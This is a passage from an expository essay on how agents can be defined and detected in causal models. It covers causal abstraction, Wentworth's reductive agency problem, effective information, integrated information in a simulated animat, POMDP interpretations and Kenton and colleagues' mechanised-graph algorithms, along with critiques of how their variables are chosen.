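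Sutter and colleagues also showed this with language models whose weights were random. The task was to identify who receives something in a sentence, so that "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". An untrained model has learned nothing about English, yet they found mappings under which it passed the test 100% of the time.

Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. This suggests penalising complicated mappings, much as one can count the code needed to interpret a grid of cells as playing chess. Their theorem concerns neural networks and does not automatically apply to gardens, but it shows that agreement under intervention can be weak evidence when the mapping is unrestricted.

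Causal abstraction tests whether a higher-level model is faithful to a low-level one, given the allowed interventions and a proposed mapping between the two models. A model of tap, water and grass can pass, and so can a model of two hoses that nobody controls, so the test cannot be used to determine which faithful models contain agents.

### Wentworth's reductive agency problem

In *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models* (2020), Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, asks how an agent can arise from parts that are not agents, which he calls the reductive agency problem.

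On his account, an agent chooses actions using a model of what they will cause. In one example, someone can invest up to one dollar, and the payout depends on the amount. If somebody fixes the payout in advance, an agent will invest nothing because investing no longer achieves anything, whereas an investment that is an ordinary variable and merely happens to have the best value will stay the same.

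Wentworth draws this by enclosing part of a causal graph in a cloud. An arrow from the cloud to a node means that the node depends on the rules and arrows inside the cloud, not only on the current values of the variables there. An agent's decision is inside the cloud and also has an arrow from the cloud pointing to it, because the decision depends on a model of its own effects. In Jones's case, the cloud would contain the decision, the sprinkler and the grass. If watering stopped making the grass green, an arrow inside the cloud would disappear, and Jones would stop watering.

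Wentworth's first answer is that adding arrows to an ordinary causal graph can't solve the problem. Each new arrow only makes one variable depend on the value of another, which never produces a cloud. His second answer is that a low-level model without clouds might have a higher-level model that contains them. For this to work, changing the low-level model has to give the same results as changing what is inside a cloud.

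His example is an outlier detector. Suppose ten thermometers measure the temperature of a greenhouse, each accurate to within a tenth of a degree. The detector lights up if any reading differs from the others by more than one degree.

1. In the low-level model, arrows run from the greenhouse temperature to the ten readings and from the readings to the detector. All these arrows are ordinary.
2. If nobody interferes, the readings always agree closely, so the detector stays dark whether the greenhouse is at 10 degrees or 30.
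3. Someone now sets one thermometer to 40 degrees when the greenhouse is at 20. This intervention deletes the arrow from the greenhouse temperature to that reading.
4. The reading no longer agrees with the other nine, and the detector lights up.
5. In a higher-level model, one can therefore draw a cloud around the temperature and the readings, with an arrow from the cloud to the detector. The detector lights up when an arrow in the cloud is missing.

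The correspondence isn't perfect. If someone happens to set the thermometer to 20 degrees, the arrow is missing but the detector stays dark.

The example shows how a variable can respond to a change in causal structure even though every low-level arrow carries only ordinary values. But Wentworth points out that the example doesn't contain an agent, because the detector is outside its own cloud. The detector does not act on the thermometers, and its state does not depend on any model of what lighting up would achieve. He leaves open which low-level models have higher-level versions with agents in them, and which questions about the low-level model could be answered correctly using those versions.

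Another difficulty is that if somebody replaces Jones's lawn with grass that needs no water, his decision can change only after some physical trace of the replacement reaches him, such as light from grass that stays green through a drought. A physical model of an agent needs such a path, and the higher-level model has to summarise it as an arrow from a cloud.

Unlike the test for causal abstraction, Wentworth's proposal is specifically about agents. It also counts against the claim that agents must be primitive nodes, because on his account being an agent depends on how a decision relates to the rest of a model. But Wentworth chose the measurements, the detector and the greenhouse's counterpart himself, so the example does not show how to find suitable variables.

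In 2022 Wentworth still regarded the problem as unsolved. In the AXRP podcast episode *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he discussed the bacterium *E. coli*, which seems to make inferences and pursue goals. Biologists model it with large systems of equations that are about as hard to interpret as the inside of a neural network. He said there was no good way to get from such equations to a description of an agent.

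### Choosing a scale by effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues offered a way to choose among higher-level descriptions by giving each one a score. The score, called effective information, measures how well causes determine effects at a given scale. To calculate it, one sets a system to each of its states equally often and asks how much its next state reveals about the state it was set to. The answer is in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair yes-or-no question. The formula is

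effective information = uncertainty about the next state overall − average uncertainty about the next state once the starting state is known.

A marble sits on a shaking tray with three shallow hollows, A, B and C, and one deep hole, D. If it is in any of the shallow hollows, it is equally likely to be in A, B or C a second later, but once in D it never moves.

If somebody places the marble in each of the four positions equally often, its next position is equally likely to be any of the four, so the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once the starting position is known, the uncertainty is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits for A, B and C, and zero for D. The average over the four starting positions is ¾ × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

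We can group A, B and C into a single state, "loose", and call D "stuck". The marble then never changes state. If it starts in each of the two states equally often, there is one bit of uncertainty about its next state, and none once the starting state is known. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, higher than before, even though the grouped description omits the marble's exact position.

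Four positions can be grouped in only 15 ways, so one can score every grouping. When a group contains several positions, the calculation uses each equally often.

| States in the description | Effective information (bits) |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separately | 0.81 |
| A or B; C; D | 0.92 |
| A, B or C; D | 1.00 |
| A or B; C or D | 0.08 |
| A; B; C or D | 0.07 |
| A; B, C or D | 0.01 |
| All four together | 0.00 |

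The other eight groupings differ from these only by swapping A, B and C, so "loose or stuck" has the highest score. A computer could find it without being told what to look for, which is a counterexample to the claim that only somebody who already sees the higher-level pattern can choose the right function. But nothing on the tray is an agent, and any system with the same probabilities would have the same effective information.

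The advantage of the grouped description also depends on how often the marble starts in each state. Starting it loose half the time means placing it in A, B and C one-sixth of the time each, and in D the other half. With those proportions, the ungrouped description also scores 1 bit. Grouping cannot add information, because anyone who knows the marble's exact position also knows whether it is stuck. The grouped description's advantage comes from the rule that every state should count equally.

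Calculating effective information requires the states, their transition probabilities and that rule to be given. It also requires a search, which is easy when the states are four positions but infeasible when they are all the possible arrangements of 300,000 cubes.

### A simulated agent made of logic gates

In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) applied a related measure to something that does look like an agent, a simulated creature, or "animat", in a world 16 units wide and 36 high. Blocks fall diagonally, one at a time, and the animat has to catch those of size 3 and 6 and avoid those of size 4 and 5. It is three units wide, has two sensors that detect a block overhead, and can move one unit left or right at each step. It makes the right choice 97.7% of the time.

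The researchers described its control network at two scales. The higher-level description has seven parts: two sensors, two motors, and three internal nodes that all influence one another. The lower-level description has 72 elements, nearly all of them simple logic gates. Each internal node or motor consists of 10 to 17 gates, and four updates of the gates make up one update of the node. The node's state is the state of its output gate after those four updates, and the higher-level description omits the states of the other gates.

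They then calculated integrated information, written Φ, which comes from a theory of consciousness. Roughly, it measures how much a system's parts constrain one another's past and future states in ways that depend on their connections. To compute it, one cuts the connections from one part of the system to the rest and measures how much these constraints change. Φ is the smallest change that any such cut makes. It is zero if influence runs only one way between two parts of the system.

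| | Gates | Grouped nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the three internal nodes | 43 | 3 |
| Average integrated information of each mechanism | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Φ of the whole system | 0.032 | 0.213 |

Φ was therefore more than six times as high at the larger scale. The researchers tested the same cuts at both scales, so that grouping couldn't raise the score by hiding a weak connection inside a node. Adding the sensors or motors would have reduced Φ to zero, because signals pass through them in only one direction. Under this measure, the boundary therefore encloses only the three internal nodes, and the animat's own sensors and motors are part of its environment.

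The result shows that a score can favour a higher-level description of an agent without using any information about its goals. It does not show that the score alone would have been enough to find this description, because the researchers started with a seven-part network from an earlier evolutionary simulation and then built each internal node and motor out of gates. They also say that an exhaustive search was not feasible, so a smaller set of gates or an intermediate grouping might score higher.

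A second analysis gives better evidence that one could discover the grouping from the gate-level model. Albantakis and colleagues traced the causes of one of the animat's leftward movements back through the gates for 31 updates. The total strength of the causes peaked every four updates, at the output gates of the three internal nodes. These peaks show the timescale of the higher-level description and some of the gates that matter most to it. A researcher who knew only the wiring and the record of the gates' states could have found the peaks, but would still have had to pick out the movement as the event to explain.

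Integrated information is nevertheless a poor test for agency. It doesn't refer to goals, and a system's parts can strongly constrain one another even if the system isn't trying to achieve anything. A network in which signals run only from input to output has a Φ of zero, even if it plays Go well. Orseau and colleagues classified AlphaGo's move-choosing network as an agent, so the two measures can give different results for the same system.

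### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, reintroduce goals and beliefs. They assume that the system's physical behaviour is already known, and ask whether one can consistently interpret its physical states as beliefs that guide its actions. Dennett instead asked whether treating something as an agent improves predictions.

The analysis starts with a machine that has internal states, inputs and outputs. Each input moves the machine to a new state, possibly at random, and its current state determines its output. An interpretation then adds a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard kind of decision problem. It consists of a hidden situation, possible actions, observations that give clues about the situation, and a reward for each action in each situation.

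The interpretation assigns a belief ψ(m) to every machine state m, where a belief is a probability distribution over hidden situations. It has to satisfy two conditions. When an input moves the machine from m to a new state m′, the belief ψ(m′) must be what Bayes' rule gives when somebody with the belief ψ(m) observes that input. And the output must always be the best action given the belief:

output(m) = π*(ψ(m)),

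where π* is the policy that earns the highest expected reward over time.

For example, a sprinkler controller's only internal state might be a counter that starts at zero, goes up by one after each dry day and goes down by one after each rainy day. The sprinkler runs whenever the counter is at 1 or more. For the decision problem, suppose the hidden situation is the season, which is either dry or wet and does not change. A day is dry with probability 80% in the dry season and 20% in the wet season. Watering earns 1 point in the dry season and loses 2 in the wet season, and not watering earns nothing.

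We can interpret a count of zero as a 50% belief that the season is dry. Each dry day should then multiply the odds of a dry season by 80/20 = 4, and each rainy day should divide them by 4. So a count of 1 represents odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, and a count of 2 represents 16 to 1, or about 94%. The counter therefore follows Bayes' rule exactly. Watering is worthwhile when the probability of a dry season is more than two thirds, which is true at a count of 1 but not at zero, so the outputs are also optimal. The controller and this decision problem together meet the definition of an agent.

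Now suppose the counter returns to zero whenever it rains. After three dry days, the odds of a dry season are 64 to 1, and one rainy day should reduce them only to 16 to 1. But the counter goes to zero, which represents even odds, so the interpretation fails, though a different one might succeed.

An interpretation can itself coarse-grain the physical states, because it can assign the same belief to several of them. For example, if the controller's screen is sometimes lit and sometimes dark, the interpretation can assign the same belief to a count of 1 in both cases. The higher-level description then leaves out the screen because it makes no difference to what the machine believes or does. The rule for grouping states involves agency, but nobody has to choose the groups separately from the interpretation.

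However, the definition is easy to satisfy. For example, a timer that turns on the sprinkler at seven every morning can satisfy it. The hidden situation can be an imaginary clock that always matches the timer, with a point awarded for turning on the sprinkler when the clock reaches seven and for leaving it off at other times. The timer then counts as having correct beliefs about the clock and acting perfectly on them. The same construction works for any deterministic machine if the hidden situation copies the machine's state and the reward goes to whatever the machine does in that state.

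The definition permits this because neither the hidden situation nor the goal has to correspond to anything physical. Biehl and Virgo have a good reason to allow this, since an agent can be wrong about its environment and still reason consistently. But the timer resembles Dennett's lectern, whose beliefs and desires he chose to fit what it would do anyway. Excluding the timer would require a further condition, such as a penalty for complicated interpretations.

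The definition is also too strict. Jones probably doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly when he looks at the sky, so the definition rules out the natural interpretation of his behaviour, even though it allows the contrived interpretation of the timer. Biehl and Virgo leave out approximate reasoning for simplicity, and they do not claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs and goals.

Biehl and Virgo call a machine together with a decision problem an agent, so one machine can form several agents when paired with different decision problems. Like Orseau and colleagues, they take the machine and its inputs and outputs as given. They acknowledge that picking out a candidate system from a physical universe may require a separate account of individuals or boundaries.

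They compare their approach with that of Kenton and colleagues, who also consider the process that created a system. The timer shows why considering that process might help. Its behaviour fits the imaginary goal perfectly, but whoever set it was not trying to match an imaginary clock, and would have set it differently if the grass had needed water in the evening.

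## 2022: agents found by causal experiment

Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on the difference between a device such as the sprinkler timer and the person who set it. The timer would start the sprinkler at seven even if the grass didn't need water. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, or its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

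To apply the definition, an experimenter must change how the world responds to the system and check whether the system changes too. The experimenter doesn't need to know in advance which part of the system makes decisions or what those decisions are meant to achieve.

### Rules as variables

Wentworth used a cloud to show that a decision can depend on the rules in a causal model. Kenton and colleagues represented the same kind of dependence with ordinary arrows by giving each rule its own variable.

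In Mr Jones's garden, whether the sprinkler is on and how green the grass is are object-level variables. Each has a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule by which it depends on its causes. The grass's mechanism variable describes how greenness depends on water, and the sprinkler's is Jones's watering policy. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues draw an arrow from the grass's mechanism to the policy, because Jones would change his habits if the lawn needed less water. They draw no arrow to the policy from the greenness of the grass on a particular morning, because the policy is already in force by then.

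A mechanised graph contains both object-level and mechanism variables. The object-level variables can't form loops, but the mechanism variables can, since two people's policies may each depend on the other's.

Repeating a task gives a practical way to distinguish interventions on mechanisms from interventions on object-level variables. Suppose an experimenter puts a mouse into the same small maze hundreds of times, and the mouse can learn only from earlier rounds. The experimenter intervenes on a mechanism by changing the maze in every round and waiting until the mouse's behaviour settles. An intervention on an object-level variable changes something in a single round, after the mouse has finished learning.

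Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. For example, the physical law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in flat countries as in mountainous ones. Agents violate this assumption because a change in how the world works changes their policies. Kenton and colleagues therefore search for agents by looking for arrows between mechanisms.

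### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It sets off left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The chance of getting cheese by setting off to the right is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

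Setting off to the left gives the remaining 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two chances swap and the mouse should go left. A change in the ice can have the same effect.

| Ends up on chosen side (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
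| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The model has three object-level variables: the direction the mouse chooses, the position it reaches, and whether it gets cheese. Their mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor and the placement of the cheese. Algorithm 1 takes every ordered pair of these six variables, holds the other four fixed, changes one member of the pair and checks whether the other responds. The 30 pairs yield seven arrows:

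1. Changing the direction changes the position, and changing the position changes whether the mouse gets cheese. With the position fixed, the direction makes no further difference. So there is an arrow from direction to position and another from position to cheese.
2. Each mechanism affects its own object-level variable, which adds three arrows.
3. Moving the cheese changes the policy, so an arrow runs from placement to policy.
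4. Changing the ice also changes the policy, so an arrow runs from iciness to policy.

Changing the mouse's policy affects neither the ice nor the placement of the cheese, so no arrows run the other way.

### From adaptation to aims

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the placement of the cheese, but it wants cheese and doesn't care about standing on one side for its own sake. To detect this, the experimenter needs to disconnect a variable from its causes. A structural mechanism intervention does this by giving the variable a new rule, so that it no longer depends on its object-level causes. For instance, the experimenter could toss a coin each round to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where the mouse ends up. Because this changes a mechanism, the mouse can learn about it.

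Take an arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow terminal if it passes two tests:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's under at least one intervention that stops W from affecting anything else in the model.
- V's mechanism no longer responds to W's under any intervention that stops V from affecting anything else in the model.

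Passing both suggests that something adapts V for the sake of W itself, and does so because of what V brings about.

The arrow from cheese placement to policy is terminal. Getting cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing downstream of it to disconnect. If the experimenter then uses a coin toss to decide which square to carry the mouse to, regardless of the direction the mouse chose, the mouse has no reason to respond to the placement of the cheese. The arrow from iciness to policy is not terminal, because the mouse stops responding to the ice once a coin decides whether it gets cheese and its position no longer matters.

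Algorithm 2 turns these results into a game graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. All others are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, direction is a decision, cheese is a utility, position is a chance variable, and there is one agent.

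Kenton, Kumar and colleagues' summary for general readers, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), describes terminal arrows using only the test that disconnects W. Another of their examples shows why the full definition also disconnects V. A recommendation service picks articles to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Researchers had proposed this design so that the service would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But developers usually build the user model from past users' clicks, so if articles influenced people differently, the model's rule for predicting clicks would change. This would happen even though the prediction affects nothing else in the causal model, so the arrow isn't terminal and the prediction doesn't count as anybody's decision.

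That arrow still matters for safety. If the way articles influence people changes, the predictor changes and the service's policy changes in response, so the service adapts to its own influence on people. The game graph can't represent this because it has no mechanism variables.

Algorithm 3 does the reverse, converting a game graph into a mechanised graph. It draws an arrow to a decision's mechanism from every mechanism that could affect which policy is best. Applying Algorithm 2 to the result restores the original game graph. But converting a mechanised graph to a game graph and back can lose arrows, such as the one into the predictor. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust an incentive analysis based on a game graph only if no mechanisms except those of decisions respond to other mechanisms.

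### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. Decisions and utilities fall into separate connected groups, one for each agent, and each group contains at least one decision and one utility that the agent's decisions can affect. Two agents therefore can't share a utility.
2. Every agent always chooses the best policy for its own utility, given the policies of the others, whatever mechanisms the experimenter changes.
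3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good policies without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows point to.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes by any deterministic rule, in a way that agents can learn about.

The proof applies these assumptions to any decision with two options, 0 and 1, that leads to one of its agent's utilities. The experimenter can set the rules for the variables after the decision so that each copies the one before it and the utility equals the decision. The agent then chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the last rule, so that choosing 1 gives a utility of 0, the agent chooses 0. Algorithm 1 draws the arrow because the policy has responded to the utility's mechanism.

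The theorem assumes that the system already has a true game graph, with real decisions and utilities, and proves that the experiment recovers it. It doesn't prove that everything the experiment labels as a decision is one, because the fourth assumption excludes systems in which something that isn't a decision would pass the tests. Kenton and colleagues also list weaker conditions under which the method finds every decision but may report false ones.

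This doesn't make the experiment itself circular. A proof that a thermometer is accurate also assumes that a true temperature exists, but someone can use the thermometer without already knowing the temperature. Algorithm 1 receives no labels for decisions or utilities, and it can return a negative result. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a chain of three variables, each causing the next, whose mechanisms don't respond to one another. It finds no arrows between the mechanisms, so Algorithm 2 identifies no agents.

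The assumptions exclude some ordinary cases. When a robot and a human both try to satisfy the human's preferences, they share a utility, and Algorithm 2 wrongly combines them into one agent. The algorithm also misses agents that benefit only by influencing other agents' policies. Suppose Jones pays a neighbour to keep the cats indoors. The payment directly benefits only the neighbour, and Jones benefits from what the neighbour does in return. No path of object-level arrows runs from the payment to Jones's utility, so the algorithm labels the payment a chance event.

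The paper's first abstract describes an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. The journal version's abstract, reprinted in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds the qualification "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

### Thermostats and their makers

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent.

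They treat many AI systems the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. Developers often freeze the policy once training ends, and a frozen policy generally doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Retraining it in the changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent, while the frozen policy alone usually isn't. Humans are agents without an added training process, since they can adapt when someone tells them that their actions now have different consequences.

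A rock that rolled into a pipe by chance could be identical to one that a plumber chose to fit the pipe, but only the plumber's rock, together with the plumber's choice, forms an agent. An experimenter could not tell the two rocks apart by examining the pipe as it is now, and would have to repeat the process that put the rock there or reason about what would have happened. That is feasible for software that developers can retrain, but much harder for a product of evolution.

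Including the creation process also makes the agent harder to locate. A thermostat is a box on a wall, but a thermostat together with its creation process includes designers who may have worked decades ago in another country. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of the paper, co-author Tom Everitt suggests distinguishing "proper agents", which adapt by themselves, from things that inherit their agency from whatever made them. He counts humans as proper agents and says spinal reflexes inherit their agency, because a reflex would be different only if humans had evolved in a different world.

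MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over many generations. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and what range of changes it can cope with. On this view, whether a thermostat adapts depends partly on how long the experimenter waits and whether engineers can replace it in the meantime.

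Language models complicate the case of frozen policies. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can teach a language model some things through its prompt, the text it receives, without altering the model itself. Whether this changes its policy depends on whether the causal model includes the prompt as a variable. If it does, the policy is a fixed rule for turning prompts into replies; otherwise, a new prompt looks like a new policy.

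### One thermometer, three models

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels their algorithms assign depend on which variables the modeller includes. If a model omits a utility but includes its direct causes, the algorithms label those causes as utilities. If it omits a decision but includes its direct effects, they label the effects as decisions.

The paper's example has three variables: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer that a factory makes from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. One modeller includes all three in a model. The designer would draw a different blueprint if the factory interpreted blueprints by another convention, or if people measured temperature on another scale. The algorithms therefore label the blueprint as a decision and the correctness of the readings as its utility.

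A modeller who ignores the blueprint finds that a change of temperature scale affects which thermometer gets made, so the thermometer becomes the decision instead. A third modeller includes the blueprint and the thermometer but not the readings, and finds that the designer's decision is meant to produce a particular kind of thermometer.

| Variables included | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct readings |
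|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| Thermometer and readings | – | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | Decision | Utility | – |

The thermometer is a chance event in one model, a decision in another and a utility in the third. These results don't contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between models. If the model includes the blueprint, the mechanism is the rule by which the factory turns a blueprint into a thermometer. If it doesn't, the mechanism is how likely the factory is to produce each kind of thermometer, which does respond to the temperature scale.

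Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a frame and say that decisions and utilities are relative to it. This is a weaker claim than the one Abel and colleagues later made about agency itself. The modeller chooses the frame, but can't then choose which of its variables are decisions or utilities. For example, a modeller who includes all three variables can't make the thermometer a decision by preferring to see it that way. All three models show that somebody is designing for a purpose, but which variable is the decision and which is the utility differs between them.

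### Two agents or one

The number of agents can also depend on which variables the model includes. Some reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a one-step version, the action affects the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is higher when that prediction is closer to the actual reward.

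Suppose action 1 leads to a good state 20% of the time and action 2 leads to it 70% of the time. The program receives a reward of 1 with probability 90% in the good state and 10% in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts an average reward of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for action 1 and 0.66 for action 2, so the actor takes action 2. If the experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic's predictions swap too, and the actor takes action 1. But if the experimenter swaps the effects while holding the critic's predictions at their old values, the actor still takes action 2. So the state's mechanism affects the critic directly and the actor only through the critic. The algorithms find two agents, and neither has the reward as its utility.

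A coarser model includes only the action, the state and the reward. Because it leaves out the critic, swapping the effects changes the actor's policy directly, and the algorithms now find one agent, whose utility is the reward.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had questioned the use of such diagrams because in one plausible version the critic is the only agent. That version implies that the program isn't trying to influence the state of the world or its reward, when in practice it plainly is. Kenton and colleagues explain that this diagram is wrong because the actor adapts too, as the experiment would reveal.

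They also described the coarser model as accurate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that they gave no argument for this, and supplies a proof. The paper extends the consistency condition for higher-level models to cover changes in mechanisms, then shows that the two models predict the same action however actions affect the state and the state affects the reward. But the coarser model has no variable for the critic, so it can't predict the effect of tampering with the critic's predictions.

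Combining agents isn't always legitimate, even when they want the same thing. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If each responds only to what the other is doing, they can get stuck at 0, since either would lose by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Treating the pair as one agent would therefore give wrong predictions, unless the two reasoned in a way that let them coordinate.

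Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When countries decided by median vote, the errors were 89% smaller than those from assuming that pollution would stay the same. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the errors were 9% larger. So modellers can propose any grouping and then test whether it behaves as one agent.

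### The experiment at the level of cubes

Suppose somebody tried the same experiment on the 300,000 cubes of Jones's garden. Each cube's mechanism is the physical law by which its contents depend on what was in and around it an instant earlier. If the experimenter changed that law in the lawn's cubes so that the grass stayed green without water, light from the grass would reach Jones and eventually change the contents of the cubes he occupies, but the law in those cubes would stay the same. No cube's mechanism would respond to a change in any other's, so the algorithms would find no agents, just as they find none in the chain of three variables.

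Jørgensen and colleagues prove a related result about when an agent can appear in a higher-level model. They first exclude trivial agents, since anything counts as pursuing a goal that is equally satisfied whatever happens. A non-trivial agent must behave differently under some change of mechanisms. Roughly, they show that a variable in a faithful higher-level model can't be a non-trivial agent if the low-level mechanisms behind it never respond to other mechanisms and the higher-level model preserves every detail of what the variable depends on.

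Physical laws don't respond to one another, so agents can appear only in higher-level models that leave something out. In the garden example, the model leaves out the physical trace by which Jones learns about his lawn. His response to a new kind of grass then appears as a direct arrow from the grass's mechanism to his policy. Kenton and colleagues derive such an arrow for a simple learning program by leaving out its earlier rounds.

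By this definition, finding agents requires a higher-level model than the physical one, but agents don't have to be primitive nodes of that model. The direction in which a mouse sets off is an ordinary, measurable variable, and it counts as a decision because of how its mechanism responds to other mechanisms.

In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary, Zachary Kenton says he expects coarse-graining to change the number of agents but not whether there are any, though he has no results on this. The cubes are a counterexample if one starts from physics, because they contain no agents by this test, while the coarser model of sprinkler and grass contains one. The paper, however, says that the level of coarse-graining may affect whether the method discovers agents at all.

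### Advice on choosing variables

Kenton and colleagues advise modellers on choosing the variables that their algorithms need. It should be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable and its mechanism. The possible values of a variable should cover every case without overlapping. Modellers should also decide whether something is an object-level variable or a mechanism. Earlier work on programs whose actions a human can override had drawn the program's policy, a mechanism, as an object-level variable, which wrongly suggested that the program could see whether the human had intervened before it acted.

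One piece of advice does mention agents, namely that variables should represent things the modeller is concerned with, "either as means of influence for an agent" or as valuable in themselves. To follow it, the modeller needs a possible agent in mind before the experiment starts, as we would expect if the circularity objection is correct.

The method can work without that advice, however. Suppose a physicist studying how things slide on ice records only which way each object sets off and where it stops. Making the ice more slippery changes where a marble stops but not which way it sets off. For the mouse, a large enough change in the ice also reverses the direction it chooses, after enough rounds. The algorithms would label the direction a decision and the final position a utility. The physicist would have found an agent without looking for one, but would think it was trying to reach the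 right-hand square, because they never recorded the cheese.

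## From 2022: who chooses the variables?

The physicist was wrong about the mouse because a variable was missing. Critics of Kenton and colleagues raised the more basic question of where the variables come from. Someone could accept that the experiment works on a good list of variables and still doubt that anybody could write that list without already knowing roughly where the agent is.

### Three objections

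Ryan Carey, who has worked with Everitt on analysing incentives in causal diagrams, commented on Kenton and colleagues' summary of the paper. He accepted that the definition works on a model whose variables are "neatly divided into object-level and mechanism nodes". But nothing in a physical system labels one part as a policy, so somebody has to make the division first.

Carey also saw a difficulty in having to decide which of a policy's causes count as representations. An action can't change the policy that produced it, because the policy came first. So if a mouse's policy depends on what its actions do, it must depend on something that represents their effects, such as a memory of earlier rounds. Carey asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle would have to be. He suspected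 that such questions have no objectively right answers. He thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

Another commenter, Roman Leventov, objected to the mechanism variables. A mechanism is a rule, which an observer can often only infer from the events it governs. Leventov argued that if nobody can change the rule or measure it separately, the mechanism variable exists only in the modeller's mind and could be anything. He would also reverse some arrows, for example by replacing the arrow from the rule for the cheese to the cheese with one from the cheese to the mouse's belief about the rule, since the mouse forms that belief by watching.

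For the mouse, this objection confuses the ice with beliefs about the ice. The experimenter can scatter sand on the floor, and the mouse will slip less regardless of what anyone believes. The objection is stronger where no experiment is possible, as with the ant, whose evolution nobody can rerun with different battles. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary data, in which variables often have no well-defined interventions. It treats full manipulability as the exception and uses a framework in which the modeller must state which interventions exist.

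Leventov also questioned the distinction between slow rules and quick events. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by assuming that the mouse learns only between rounds. But a person can drop a policy after a single surprise, and other people may take that into account when choosing their own policies.

A forum user called Darcy raised the problem that agents can move. Suppose computer-controlled players roam the world of the video game Minecraft, and a modeller represents that world as a lattice, with one node for the colour at each place. No node represents a player, because players move from place to place. Darcy guessed that the experiment would label everything as an agent. Useful variables would have to be functions of many places. Darcy asked how to find those functions automatically, and how to ensure that an intervention on one of them corresponds to something an experimenter can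 do.

### The mouse drawn as places and moments

The mouse-on-ice example is small enough to test Darcy's guess by hand. The redrawn version below is an illustration that does not come from the paper or its critics. Its variables describe what each place contains at each moment, and none of them represents the direction in which the mouse sets off.

Suppose first that the places are tiny cells, including those in the mouse's brain, and that the graph covers every round. The mouse still learns. When the cheese moves to the left, smells reach its nose from a different side, connections in its brain strengthen or weaken, and after enough rounds its legs push the other way. But these changes are all in what the cells contain. The physical laws in the cells stay the same, as they do in the cubes of Jones's garden, so the algorithm finds no agent.

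The result can change if the graph covers only the last round. The brain's cells at the start of that round have no causes in the model, so their mechanism is how likely they are to be in each state. Those probabilities depend on where the cheese has usually been. The modeller therefore creates an arrow between mechanisms by leaving out the earlier rounds.

Now suppose the modeller leaves out the brain and keeps the large squares. One variable records whether the mouse is in the left square a second after release, another whether it is in the right square, and a third whether it gets the cheese. When the cheese is usually on the right, a trained mouse sets off to the right. Because of the ice, it ends up there in 75% of rounds and on the left in 25%. When the cheese is usually on the left, the figures swap. So the rules for both squares depend on where the cheese usually is.

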